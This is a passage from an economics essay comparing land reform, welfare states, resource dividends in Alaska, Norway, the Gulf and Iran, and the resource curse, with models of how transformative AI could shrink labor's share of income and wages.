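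A Beveridge-style system would be easier to separate from wages than a Bismarck-style one. Britain already credits people with pension contributions while they raise young children or receive unemployment benefits, and anyone who lives there can use the health service without a contribution record. A government could extend these entitlements to people without work, but it would need revenue from something other than their pay.

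### Land reform in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Owning land gives a former tenant a source of income that does not depend on a wage or a pension. Tenants in prewar Japan commonly paid 50% to 60% of the harvest in rent (Chiang, Fan and Hsu 2025, *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*). Korean rents were about as high (Shin, *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*), and rents in Taiwan averaged 56.8% in 1948 (Kim and Wang 2024, *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*). All three governments bought land that owners held above a set limit and sold it to the tenants who farmed it.

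| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main years | 1947–49 | 1948–50 | 1949–53 |
| Most land a resident landlord could keep | About 1 hectare of leased land | About 3 hectares, if farming it | About 3 hectares of average rice land, or 6 of dry land |
| Price of private land | Fixed in yen at 1945 levels | 1.5 years' harvest | 2.5 years' harvest |
| Compensation | Bonds in yen | Bonds for the cash value of crops | 70% crop bonds, 30% shares in state firms |
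| Farmland redistributed | 38% | About a quarter | 24% |

Inflation made the Japanese reform close to confiscation. *The Japanese Land Reform* (Ouchi) reports that the official price of 150 kilograms of rice rose from 150 yen when the government set land prices to more than 6,200 yen in 1950. By then a tenant could buy a field for about 5% of one year's crop. The Supreme Court rejected the landlords' claim that the reform was unconstitutional.

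In South Korea, war broke out within months of the 1950 law, and by 1954 the government had paid only 28% of what it owed landlords. Many landlords sold their bonds for 30% to 60% of their value. For five years, a typical new owner owed 30% of the harvest for the land, about 23% in land tax and another 10% in local charges, together at least as much as the old rent.

Taiwan's bonds paid out in rice and sweet potatoes, and the government magazine Taiwan Review argued that landlords there, unlike those in Japan, were safe from inflation. But Chiang and colleagues note that the government overvalued both the bonds and the shares, and that ordinary holders had no ready market for them. They estimate that tenants paid about a third of the land's market value.

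### Why landlords could not stop the reforms

American officials promoted the land reforms in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, largely to keep peasants from turning to communism. The Communists' land reform in China had shown how much support a promise of land could win. Wolf Ladejinsky, an American adviser, helped design Japan's reform under the US occupation and later advised Taiwan. In South Korea, the American military government sold off the farmland that Japanese owners had left behind, which made up nearly 30% of all tenanted land. The new republic then broke up Korean-owned estates.

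The Kuomintang, which ruled Taiwan, had just lost mainland China to the Communists. It had few ties to the island's landowners, so it could take land without hurting its own supporters. Similar programs achieved little in India, the Philippines and South Vietnam, where landowners had close ties to the government. Fear of communism was present in all four cases, so it does not by itself explain where land reform succeeded. A state also needed enough independence from landlords to carry out reform.

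The economic gains are less certain than the change in ownership. *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Kim and Lee 2025) finds that rice yields in South Korea grew about five percentage points more where the share of tenanted land had been ten points higher. The study compares 1933 with 1960, so the war and other changes could have affected the result. In Taiwan, Kim and Wang find that selling public land raised yields but accounts for at most a sixth of their growth in the 1950s, and that breaking up private estates had no effect on them. For Japan, *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan* (Kawagoe 1999) concludes that reform did little to raise output, and *The Fable of Land Reform* argues that it slowed productivity growth by cutting farmers off from the credit that landlords had provided.

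Land reform could still make tenants much better off without any increase in output, because they kept what they had previously paid in rent. Japan's reform came close to something missing from the nineteenth-century emancipations, a government giving people secure land almost free of charge. Chiang and colleagues also found that the reform made voters slightly more conservative. In 1955, the right-wing parties' vote share was about 1.5 percentage points higher in localities where the share of households that had received land was 25 points higher.

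### Concessions under the threat of revolt

Bismarck and the KMT both made concessions to people they feared might otherwise support a revolution. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why an elite in that position might give people the vote rather than money. In its model, the poor are a majority. In some years they can overthrow the elite, though doing so would destroy part of the country's wealth. In other years they are too disorganized to try. The elite can promise transfers when revolt is possible but has no reason to pay once the danger has passed. If the poor get the vote, they set taxes every year, and the model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back.

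The value of the promise to a poor person is

T × [1 − β(1 − q)] / (1 − β)

Here T is the yearly transfer, q is the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and β is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. The vote is worth T / (1 − β), because the transfers never stop. In a hypothetical case where T is 10 and β is 0.9, the vote is worth 100. The promise is worth only 19 if revolt is possible one year in ten, and 82 if it is possible eight years in ten. If a revolution would gain the poor 50, the elite can buy them off with promises when revolt is possible eight years in ten, but has to give them the vote when it is possible only one year in ten.

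The model therefore predicts that people who can often threaten revolt will get transfers, while people who can rarely do so are more likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, with Europe's strongest socialist party, introduced social insurance while Britain and France extended voting rights. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed the Swing riots, and the act of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed riots in Hyde Park. They also suggest that early land reform helped delay democracy in Taiwan and South Korea.

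*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2011) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighboring countries as a measure of the threat. It found strong support for the theory. But the kind of protest also mattered. The Swing riots helped reformers win seats in 1831, but Aidt and Franck found that members of Parliament voting on the reform bill responded to peaceful meetings, demonstrations and petitions, not to violence. Other factors, such as changing values among the elite or parties competing for new supporters, probably also contributed to the change.

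The theory is weaker on the effects of extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson link wider voting rights to a fall in inequality in England and Wales between 1871 and 1901, partly through redistribution. But by Lindert's figures, British social spending was 0.85% of GDP in 1870 and 1% in 1900. Transfers that small cannot explain much of the fall, although spending on schools may have contributed.

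### Mass armies and workers' claims

Governments also needed ordinary people as soldiers. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have argued that mass conscription in the world wars strengthened the case for taxing the rich, because it was hard to justify drafting poor men without also demanding more money from rich ones. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918. In Britain, about 40% of men could not vote before the First World War. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to virtually all men over 21 and most women over 30. Beveridge wrote his plan during the Second World War, when the government was asking the whole population for sacrifices.

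Social insurance did not require war. Germany introduced its system in peacetime, and Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, built one of the most generous. Most of the growth in social spending also came after 1960. Mass armies explain sudden jumps in taxes and voting rights better than they explain the size of the welfare state. Workers can no longer rely on military service for influence as they once did, because rich countries now field much smaller armies with more advanced weapons.

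### Scheidel's thesis

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced inequality substantially. In Japan, one of his strongest cases, the richest 1% received about 20% of income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945, even before land reform.

Some of the cases above support him. Wealth became more equal in Florence and Savoy after the Black Death, and the Russian and Chinese revolutions wiped out landlords' fortunes. But such disasters did not reliably reduce inequality. Lords in Prussia and Poland responded to the same labor shortage by imposing serfdom. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1630, which killed perhaps a third of northern Italians, brought no lasting fall in inequality. The American Civil War destroyed slaveholders' wealth, but their grandsons had caught up by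 1940.

Peaceful declines in inequality are a stronger challenge to Scheidel's claim that only violent shocks substantially reduce it. The richest 1% of Swedes owned about half of private wealth early in the twentieth century and less than a fifth by 1980. Scheidel argues that the world wars led Sweden, too, to mobilize and raise taxes. The economist Daniel Waldenström instead attributes most of the decline in Western countries to ordinary families acquiring homes and pension savings, helped by schooling, voting rights and labor laws. Income inequality also fell in most Latin American countries in the 2000s without war or revolution, though only by a few points on the Gini scale. In the average rich country, income inequality each year is at least a quarter lower after taxes and transfers than before them.

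Scheidel's evidence is strongest on speed, since no peaceful reform has cut the income share of the rich as quickly as World War II did in Japan. His claim that large reductions in inequality require violence is much less secure, because most of the societies he studied had neither mass voting nor a modern tax system. Their failure to reduce inequality peacefully is weak evidence about countries that have both.

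### The pandemic payments of 2020 and 2021

During Covid-19, states with these systems could quickly send money to people who were not working. Average public social spending in OECD countries rose from 20% of GDP in 2019 to 23% in 2020. The OECD attributes more than 80% of the increase to higher spending rather than lower GDP.

The US Congress approved payments of $1,200 per adult and $500 per child on March 27, 2020, with less for people on high incomes. The first deposits arrived about two weeks later, and by early June the government had made about 159 million payments worth $267 billion. Two more rounds brought the total to about $800 billion. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, so about three-quarters of eligible workers could collect more than their previous wages. Researchers later found that this reduced job-finding only slightly, though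 many employers were closed at the time.

Britain paid furloughed workers through their employers. It announced the scheme on March 20, 2020, opened it for claims a month later, and covered 80% of wages up to 2,500 pounds a month. The scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about 70 billion pounds.

Both governments paid people quickly because they already had payroll or tax records. Americans who had not filed tax returns often waited longer, and many state unemployment offices fell weeks or months behind. Fraud in the US unemployment programs probably cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. A country that sent regular payments to everyone would need a complete register of people, which wage records do not provide.

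The payments also contributed to inflation. US consumer prices were 9.1% higher in June 2022 than a year earlier. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support had added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Shortages and energy prices also raised inflation, which passed 10% in the euro area although governments there sent out far less cash. People received money while the economy was struggling to produce what they wanted to buy. Payments that rose in line with output would put less pressure on prices.

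The payments reduced poverty sharply but briefly. The US poverty rate, by the measure that counts taxes and benefits, fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2021, even though millions of people had lost their jobs. Congress then let the payments end, including a larger child tax credit that had gone out monthly in the second half of 2021. In 2022 the poverty rate rose to 12.4%, and the rate for children rose from 5.2% to 12.4%.

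## Countries and regions that distribute resource income

Congress could end the pandemic payments because they were an emergency measure and nobody had a lasting claim to them. Some places that sell oil or minerals have shared the proceeds for decades, and most of the people who benefit do nothing to produce that income. These payments are the closest existing examples of income that does not depend on most people's work. They are enough to live on only in some Gulf states, where citizens receive much of the money as pay for government jobs.

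| | Alaska | Norway | Kuwait | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main form | Equal yearly payment | Public services and benefits | Government jobs and subsidies | Monthly cash, later also food credit |
| Rough value per person | $1,200 in 2026 | $10,000 a year | $40,000 a year per citizen | $45 a month in 2010, $1.50 in 2021 |
| Who sets the amount | Legislature, every year | Parliament, under a spending guideline | The emir and his government | Government and parliament |

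### Alaska's dividend and the fight over its size

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights on its North Slope, and legislators quickly spent it. Voters responded by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). A 1976 amendment to the state constitution requires at least a quarter of oil royalties to go into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The legislature can spend the investment income.

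Alaska's dividend began in 1982. Legislators had planned to pay people $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers, so the state paid everyone the same amount instead. Children get a full share, and new residents qualify after about a year.

The formula in state law adds up the fund's income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $25 billion over five years, 625,000 people would each receive $4,200. Payments were as low as $331 in 1984 and reached $2,072 in 2015. They depended little on the current oil price, because the fund invests around the world and the formula averages several years.

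Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and paid for most of its government with oil revenue. When the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend needs an appropriation every year like other spending. A 2018 law lets the state draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year for government and dividends together, but it left the old dividend formula in place. Since then the dividend has competed directly with schools and other services for the same money.

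The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of its unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The legislature set that year's dividend at $1,000 and added a $200 energy payment, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The old formula would have paid about $3,900. *The Friday column* (Keithley, 2026), which argues for larger dividends, puts the total difference at about $1.8 billion and quotes the Alaskan economist Matthew Berman, who called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A cut takes the same amount from a poor child as from a millionaire, whereas an income tax would take more from people who earn more.

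Alaska's constitution protects the fund better than it protects the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, which delayed such spending for almost two decades. No legislature has abolished the dividend, probably because nearly every voter receives it. The fund is not fully protected either. The state normally moves some income into the principal to offset inflation, but it has not done so for two years, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026).

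### Work and poverty in Alaska

Since everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, researchers cannot compare Alaskans who receive it with similar Alaskans who do not. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota that matched Alaska's employment, industries and population before 1982. The difference between the real and synthetic states after 1982 is their estimate of the dividend's effect.

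Employment between 1982 and 2014 was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the synthetic state, which is effectively no difference. Part-time work was 1.8 points higher, a 17% increase, mainly among married women. To see how often such gaps arise by chance, the economists repeated the comparison 1,836 times for other states and starting years. About 94% of these placebo tests produced a larger employment gap than Alaska's, but only 2% produced a larger gap in part-time work.

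Evidence from lottery winners suggests that the extra income from the dividend alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think people's spending of the dividend created local jobs that offset this. Their estimate cannot confirm this, because its margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3. Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with each other and found that the dividend did reduce hours of work. That method measures how individuals respond to extra income but misses any jobs their spending creates.

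Berman and a colleague estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. But it now amounts to less than 2% of average income in the state, so the evidence from Alaska is a weak guide to how people would behave if a payment covered all their living costs.

### Norway's fund

Norway does not pay oil income directly to individual citizens. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns large shares of the fields, and puts all its net oil revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund invests only abroad, partly to keep oil money from driving up prices and wages at home. Its value passed 20 trillion kroner in 2025, roughly $350,000 per Norwegian and nearly three times as much per person as Alaska's fund.

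Money can leave the fund only through the national budget. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that limits spending, on average over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year. This money pays for about a quarter of the government's budget. Norwegians receive it as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes than they would otherwise pay, so people who need more care benefit more.

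The guideline is not legally binding. An ordinary law governs the fund, so a parliamentary majority could change that law and spend the principal. Norwegians have no personal share to defend in court. The fund has lasted because the main parties agree on the guideline and the fund publishes its holdings and results.

Norway still has a wage-based system. Most adults have jobs, and they pay income tax and a sales tax of up to 25%. Norway's fund shows that a democracy can save a windfall for decades, but not how one would behave if most of its voters had no earnings.

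### Jobs for citizens in the Gulf

Gulf monarchies distribute oil income mainly through employment. In Kuwait, citizens make up about a third of the population, and roughly four in five working citizens have government jobs. The state also subsidizes fuel, electricity, food and housing. Salaries and subsidies took up almost 80% of its 2024–25 budget, or about $40,000 per citizen. The per-citizen figure overstates what citizens received, because foreigners also use subsidized electricity and hold some government jobs.

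This design keeps the link between income and work but weakens the other functions of wages. A secure government salary does little to reward effort or show where labor is needed, and many graduates wait for a government job rather than take a private one. The political scientist Steffen Hertog has proposed paying Kuwaitis a basic income instead, so they could take private jobs without giving up their share of the oil income.

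Migrants do most private-sector work in the smaller Gulf states and receive no share of the oil income. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they make up close to nine-tenths of the population. Their right to stay usually depends on an employer, few can ever become citizens, and the government can deport those who protest. Much of the citizens' comfort depends on these workers' low wages, so the Gulf is not an example of a society that has done without labor.

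Citizens' own claims are also less secure than they look. Rulers gave citizens more when they feared revolt. In early 2011, during the Arab uprisings, Kuwait's emir gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite pays transfers while the threat of revolt lasts. In 2020, when oil revenue fell, Saudi Arabia ended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled its sales tax to 15%. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, and within about a year his government had stripped more than 37,000 people of citizenship and the benefits attached to it.

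### Iran's cash payments

Iran had long distributed oil income by selling fuel far below world prices, which mostly helped people rich enough to use a lot of it. In December 2010 the government raised bread and energy prices to between two and nine times their previous level, according to IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*, and paid almost everyone a fixed sum in compensation. It deposited the first payments before the increase and let households withdraw them on the day prices rose.

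Iran paid heads of household 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, for each person in the household. *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022) reports that the payments covered 73 million people in 2011, about 90% of the population, and cost more than 6% of GDP. Because rich and poor received the same amount, the payment was a much larger share of income for the poor. After subtracting households' higher energy costs, it came to 44% of income for the poorest fifth of households and 3% for the richest fifth.

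Iran's poverty rate fell from 22.5% to 10.6%, according to the Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran* (2018). By 2015–16, prices had doubled while the payment stayed the same, halving its value. Poverty was back up to 14.3%, and in rural areas it rose from 20.6% to 31.1%. The government did not raise the payment until May 2022, when it also excluded the richest tenth. The new payment was 3 or 4 million rials, with more for the poorest.

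By 2021 the original payment was worth $1.50 a month. This dollar figure overstates the loss to Iranian households because the rial fell faster than local prices rose, but the loss was still very large. At 35% inflation, a fixed payment loses half its value in a little over two years. CSIS's *Iran's Food Crisis* reports that the International Monetary Fund expects 68.9% inflation in Iran for 2026, a rate that would halve the payment's value in about sixteen months.

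*As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts* (Sinaiee, 2025) describes repeated attempts to drop richer households from Iran's cash payments, which failed partly because the government had no reliable tax records. When President Hassan Rouhani proposed large cuts for 2018, parliament overruled him. But the law did not tie the payment to prices, so inflation reduced its value every year without a vote.

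The government tried a similar exchange during mass protests in January 2026. It stopped spending $10 billion a year on cheap currency for importers and gave people a monthly credit of 10 million rials, about $7, to buy certain goods (Ma, *Iran's $7 monthly payments fail to ease spiraling economic unrest*, 2026). Food prices were already rising by 64% a year, and officials admitted that the change could raise some basic prices by another 20% to 30% (Iran International, *Iran's $7 cash handout plan draws warnings over inflation, feasibility*, 2026). The protests continued. By August a dollar cost 2 million rials, according to Iran International, so the same credit would have been worth $5. In October, under an American blockade, the government said it was preparing to raise the credit (Republika, *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar*, 2026).

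### Did Iranians work less?

Iranian politicians often claimed that cash transfers made poor people lazy. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) tested this claim on a payment equal to 28% of median income per person, which makes it a far stronger test than Alaska's dividend.

About 30% of households registered too late to receive money in the first three months. The economists followed the same families over time and found that those paid early did not change how much they worked compared with those paid late. They also compared households by the payment's share of their income. Women and self-employed men worked somewhat more when that share was larger, perhaps because the money helped with childcare, transport or business costs. In an earlier version, however, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found that young people with weak ties to the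 labor market worked less.

Three months is a short time to quit a job, and families may not have trusted the payments to last. Higher energy prices also offset part of the payments. The study is good evidence that a basic payment worth about a quarter of a typical income does not cause people to stop working within a year or so, but it does not cover a payment large enough to replace a wage.

### The resource curse

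Economists and political scientists use "resource curse" for two claims. The economic claim is that countries rich in resources grow more slowly. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found this pattern for the 1970s and 1980s, but Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte later argued that Sachs and Warner had measured resource wealth badly by using resource exports as a share of the economy. That share is high in countries that have failed to develop other industries. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte used the value of resources in the ground instead, they found that countries with more resources grew faster.

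The political claim is more relevant to what happens when income no longer depends on workers. A government that taxes its people's earnings needs them to be productive and to comply, so they can demand something in return. A rentier state, which is funded mainly by resource income, needs its people less. It can buy support with benefits and pay for a strong police force, and its citizens may have less reason to ask how it spends money they did not pay in taxes.

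Michael Ross tested whether oil hinders democracy in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons mistake the effects of a country's earlier history for the effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that governments did not generally become less democratic as resource income grew.

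Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the long run obscured a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil industries and the money began to reach the state. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder democracy after that point. Their argument about timing is convincing, and it suggests that the curse depends on who collects the income. The size of the effect is still uncertain, since many large producers are neighbors in the Middle East with much else in common.

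Studies within single countries avoid some of these problems. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels compared Brazilian towns that received royalties from offshore oil with similar towns that did not. The oil towns reported much higher spending on housing, schools and health, but residents' living conditions barely improved, and some of the money seems to have disappeared. Luis Martínez found that local governments in Colombia improved public services more when they collected extra property tax than when they received extra oil royalties. Both results support the idea that officials are more careful with money from taxpayers, even in a democracy.

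### Why Norway and Botswana escaped

Norway had universal suffrage, a professional civil service and citizens used to paying high taxes well before companies found oil in the North Sea in 1969. Its government already answered to voters, and it still needed their taxes after the discovery. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found more generally in 2006 that resources slowed growth where the rule of law was weak and officials were corrupt, but not where institutions were good.

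Botswana was very poor when it became independent in 1966, and prospectors found diamonds there a year later. Its income per person then grew by an average of 7.7% a year until 1998, faster than anywhere else in the world. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson attribute this to institutions that limited the country's leaders. Chiefs had traditionally faced criticism in public assemblies, and this custom largely survived British rule. The leaders after independence were also cattle owners who wanted secure property for themselves. The first president, Seretse Khama, let the state take over mineral rights that had belonged to the tribes, including his own, whose land held the richest early find. This prevented a fight over who owned the diamonds.

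Botswana's success was incomplete. Its income is among the most unequally distributed in the world, and more than a fifth of workers are unemployed, because diamond mining employs few people. In 2024, with diamond sales falling, the party that had governed since independence lost the election and gave up power peacefully.

In both countries, limits on rulers came before the income. Two countries are too few to prove a theory, and good institutions are easier to identify after a country has done well. Still, this order is worrying for any country that hopes to design fair rules for sharing a windfall after a small group already controls it.

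### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like oil, AI could produce concentrated income with few workers. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made a profit of $106 billion in 2024 with about 75,000 employees, in a country of 35 million people. If AI systems did most work, there could be a similar gap between the few people who produce or own the income and the many who need a share, which is why some writers expect AI to bring its own version of the resource curse.

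The comparison between oil states and AI-driven labor displacement fails on scale, because no oil state has had to manage without labor income in the rest of the world. Oil income is a rent, meaning income from owning something scarce, above what it costs to produce, and it is limited by how much oil the world will buy. Oil states spend it on food, cars and machines that workers elsewhere make, and their customers pay for fuel largely out of wages. Norway's fund earns its returns from companies that employ millions of people. AI might also raise output of nearly everything, which oil does not, so there could be far more to share than any oil fund has had.

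Oil lies within a country's borders, so its government can claim the oil before any company extracts it. Income from AI would go first to private companies and their shareholders, most of them in a few countries. Anyone proposing AI dividends modeled on Alaska's must therefore explain how a government would acquire a share of that income, and what people in countries without large AI companies would receive.

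Even oil states depend on some workers. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production by more than half and deprived the shah's government of its main income. He fled the country the following January. With transformative AI, no group of workers could cut off a government's income in this way.

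## What AI could do to wages, and what it has done by late 2026

Past inventions took over particular tasks and left people other work to do. Transformative AI would break this pattern only if it could also do the remaining work, a condition economists can state fairly exactly. By late 2026 American workers' share of national income was at a record low, and young people were finding fewer jobs in some occupations. But workers' share had been falling since long before generative AI, and the evidence that AI caused the drop in young people's jobs is suggestive but incomplete.

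### When AI replaces work and when it makes work scarcer

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe an economy that needs two things. One is physical capital, which includes robots and computer chips as well as buildings and machines. The other is mental work to direct that capital, which people or AI can supply. A formula that economists often use combines the human and AI parts:

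mental work = (β · H^ω + (1 − β) · AI^ω)^(1/ω)

H is the amount of human work, AI is the amount of work that AI systems do, and β is the weight on human work. The substitution parameter ω (omega) measures how easily AI and human work can replace each other. At its maximum of 1, a unit of AI always replaces the same amount of human work. The economy could run on AI alone if ω is above zero, but production stops without people if it is below zero.

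When people and AI each receive what they add to output, the human share of the income from mental work is

human share = β · H^ω / (β · H^ω + (1 − β) · AI^ω)

With equal weights, so that β is 0.5, the share changes as follows.

| AI input compared with human input | Human share if ω = 0.5 | Human share if ω = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times | 9% | 99% |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 99.99% |

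When ω is 0.5, the formula takes square roots, so 100 times as much AI counts ten times as much as the human input, and people receive one part in eleven. When ω is −1, more AI makes human work the scarce input. If AI drafted every contract but a lawyer still had to approve each one, lawyers' time would limit the number of contracts, and clients would bid up the price of that time. The number of people grows slowly, while a company can copy an AI model onto every chip it can buy, so the sign of ω determines what happens to labor in the long run.

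Growiec and colleagues expect ω to rise as AI improves. While AI remains a tool, labor keeps a stable share of income. If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, people move to the tasks it cannot do. AI's share of income rises for a time and then falls back, because the remaining human work becomes scarce and expensive. This would resemble Engels' pause, with a long delay before most workers gained. Once AI can do every essential task, labor's share falls toward zero. Software may replace office workers before robots replace manual workers.

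In that last case, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital rather than to the owners of AI models. Anyone with a good model can run it on any available chip, and chips and robots become the scarce input. This depends on competition between AI companies. A company that controlled the only good model could charge more and keep a larger share.

The model shows what follows if ω becomes positive, but not whether it will. Past evidence mostly points the other way. Growiec and colleagues cite a study that found human mental work and digital software have complemented each other in recent decades.

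### A smaller share of a larger income

Labor's share can fall while wages rise. The same model can illustrate this if physical capital and mental work also have equal weights and the parameter between them is −1, since each is nearly useless without the other. Suppose ω is 0.5 and the economy starts with one unit each of capital, human work and AI, and then AI grows to 100 units.

| | Output | Wage (start = 100) | Labor's share of all income |
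|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 100 | 25% |
| 100 times the AI, no new capital | 1.9 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 100 times the AI, 10 times the capital | 15 | 136 | 2.3% |
| 100 times the AI, 30 times the capital | 30 | 545 | 4.5% |

The numbers are invented, and labor's starting share is lower than in any rich country, but the example shows how much wages depend on physical capital. If AI systems multiply before anyone can build more factories, power lines and robots, people and AI systems compete to direct the same limited stock of machines, and wages collapse. If capital keeps up, the wage in this example rises more than fivefold, even though labor's share falls by more than four-fifths.

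Workers could live well on higher wages even if their share of total income became tiny, but a strike would then threaten only a few percent of output.

### Wages with a ceiling

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what wages would be after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the ability to do all work with enough computing. An economist at Yale, he also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, which does not. As computing grows, firms automate all the bottleneck work. From then on, a worker is worth the computing that her work saves:

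wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to do the worker's job

Suppose an AI system needs ten units of computing to match an hour of a translator's work, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth $4. The translator can earn at most $40 an hour, because the machine would do the job for that much. Her wage does not fall to zero, because using the machine takes computing away from producing other goods. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this limit, since firms would otherwise automate those jobs too.

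Restrepo concludes that labor's share of income goes to zero while wages stay positive, because human work is worth no more than the computing that could replace it, and computing keeps growing. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the higher figure, the world's eight billion people together perform about 8 × 10^27 operations per second. If the economy's computing reached 10^30, labor would receive less than 1% of income. A 2023 estimate put the economy's computing at about 10^21, so on this measure that level is far off. But a computer may need far fewer operations than a brain to produce the same contract or spreadsheet, so labor's share could start to fall much earlier.

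He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and earn the old wage. In competitive markets, such a gain would not go unused.

This protects workers as a group but not each worker. Restrepo describes two possible transitions. If computing power is the limit, firms automate tasks gradually, and workers move to other tasks before their old ones disappear. If computing power is plentiful and better software is the limit, firms automate each task as soon as they learn how, and a worker's wage drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that fits her skills.

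### Wages below subsistence

Restrepo's argument assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that it fails if workers in the AI-free zone also need land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for it. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, centers on this possibility.

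Barnett starts from a standard production function:

output = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Here A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. AGI adds to L as if the number of workers had grown enormously, and capital can grow along with it, but land cannot. If the exponents are, for illustration, 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, then doubling both labor and capital lowers wages by about 7%. If both grow a thousandfold, wages halve unless technology doubles.

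Barnett expects that for a while, better technology would raise wages more than the scarcity of land and energy lowers them, because a larger AI workforce would also do more research. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarcity would push wages down again, as it did in most farming societies before the Industrial Revolution.

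In those societies, subsistence set a floor under wages. When wages fell below it, people died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. AI systems that could do the same work would remove the floor, since they need only electricity and hardware, and could compete with farming for land. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, public benefits or charity.

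Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning some task where their disadvantage against AI is smallest, so trade between people and AI will benefit both. Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it keeps wages above any particular level. Working horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work no longer paid for their feed.

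The two forecasts use the same economics but make different assumptions about land and energy. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both. He also notes that wages and land income combined would still rise even if wages alone fell. But that would do little for people without land, as English cottagers found after enclosure. Barnett's long-run argument is sound if the limits he describes are real, though they could be centuries away. His 20-year forecast requires something that acts sooner, such as AI growing faster than physical capital, as in the second row of the table above. Railways and power lines take years to build, but AI systems could speed up construction too, so his one-in-three estimate is a personal judgment, not a result of the model.

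### What happens when capital no longer needs labor

A fall in labor's share of income does the most harm to people who own no capital. In the past, saving by the rich partly corrected inequality because it added to the stock of capital. More hammers made each hammer less useful and each worker more valuable, so wages rose and returns on capital fell. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that this effect is why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labor in the United States.

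Full automation would end the correction, because robots would stay useful without people to operate them. Capital could then keep growing without raising wages much, and its share of income would approach 100%.

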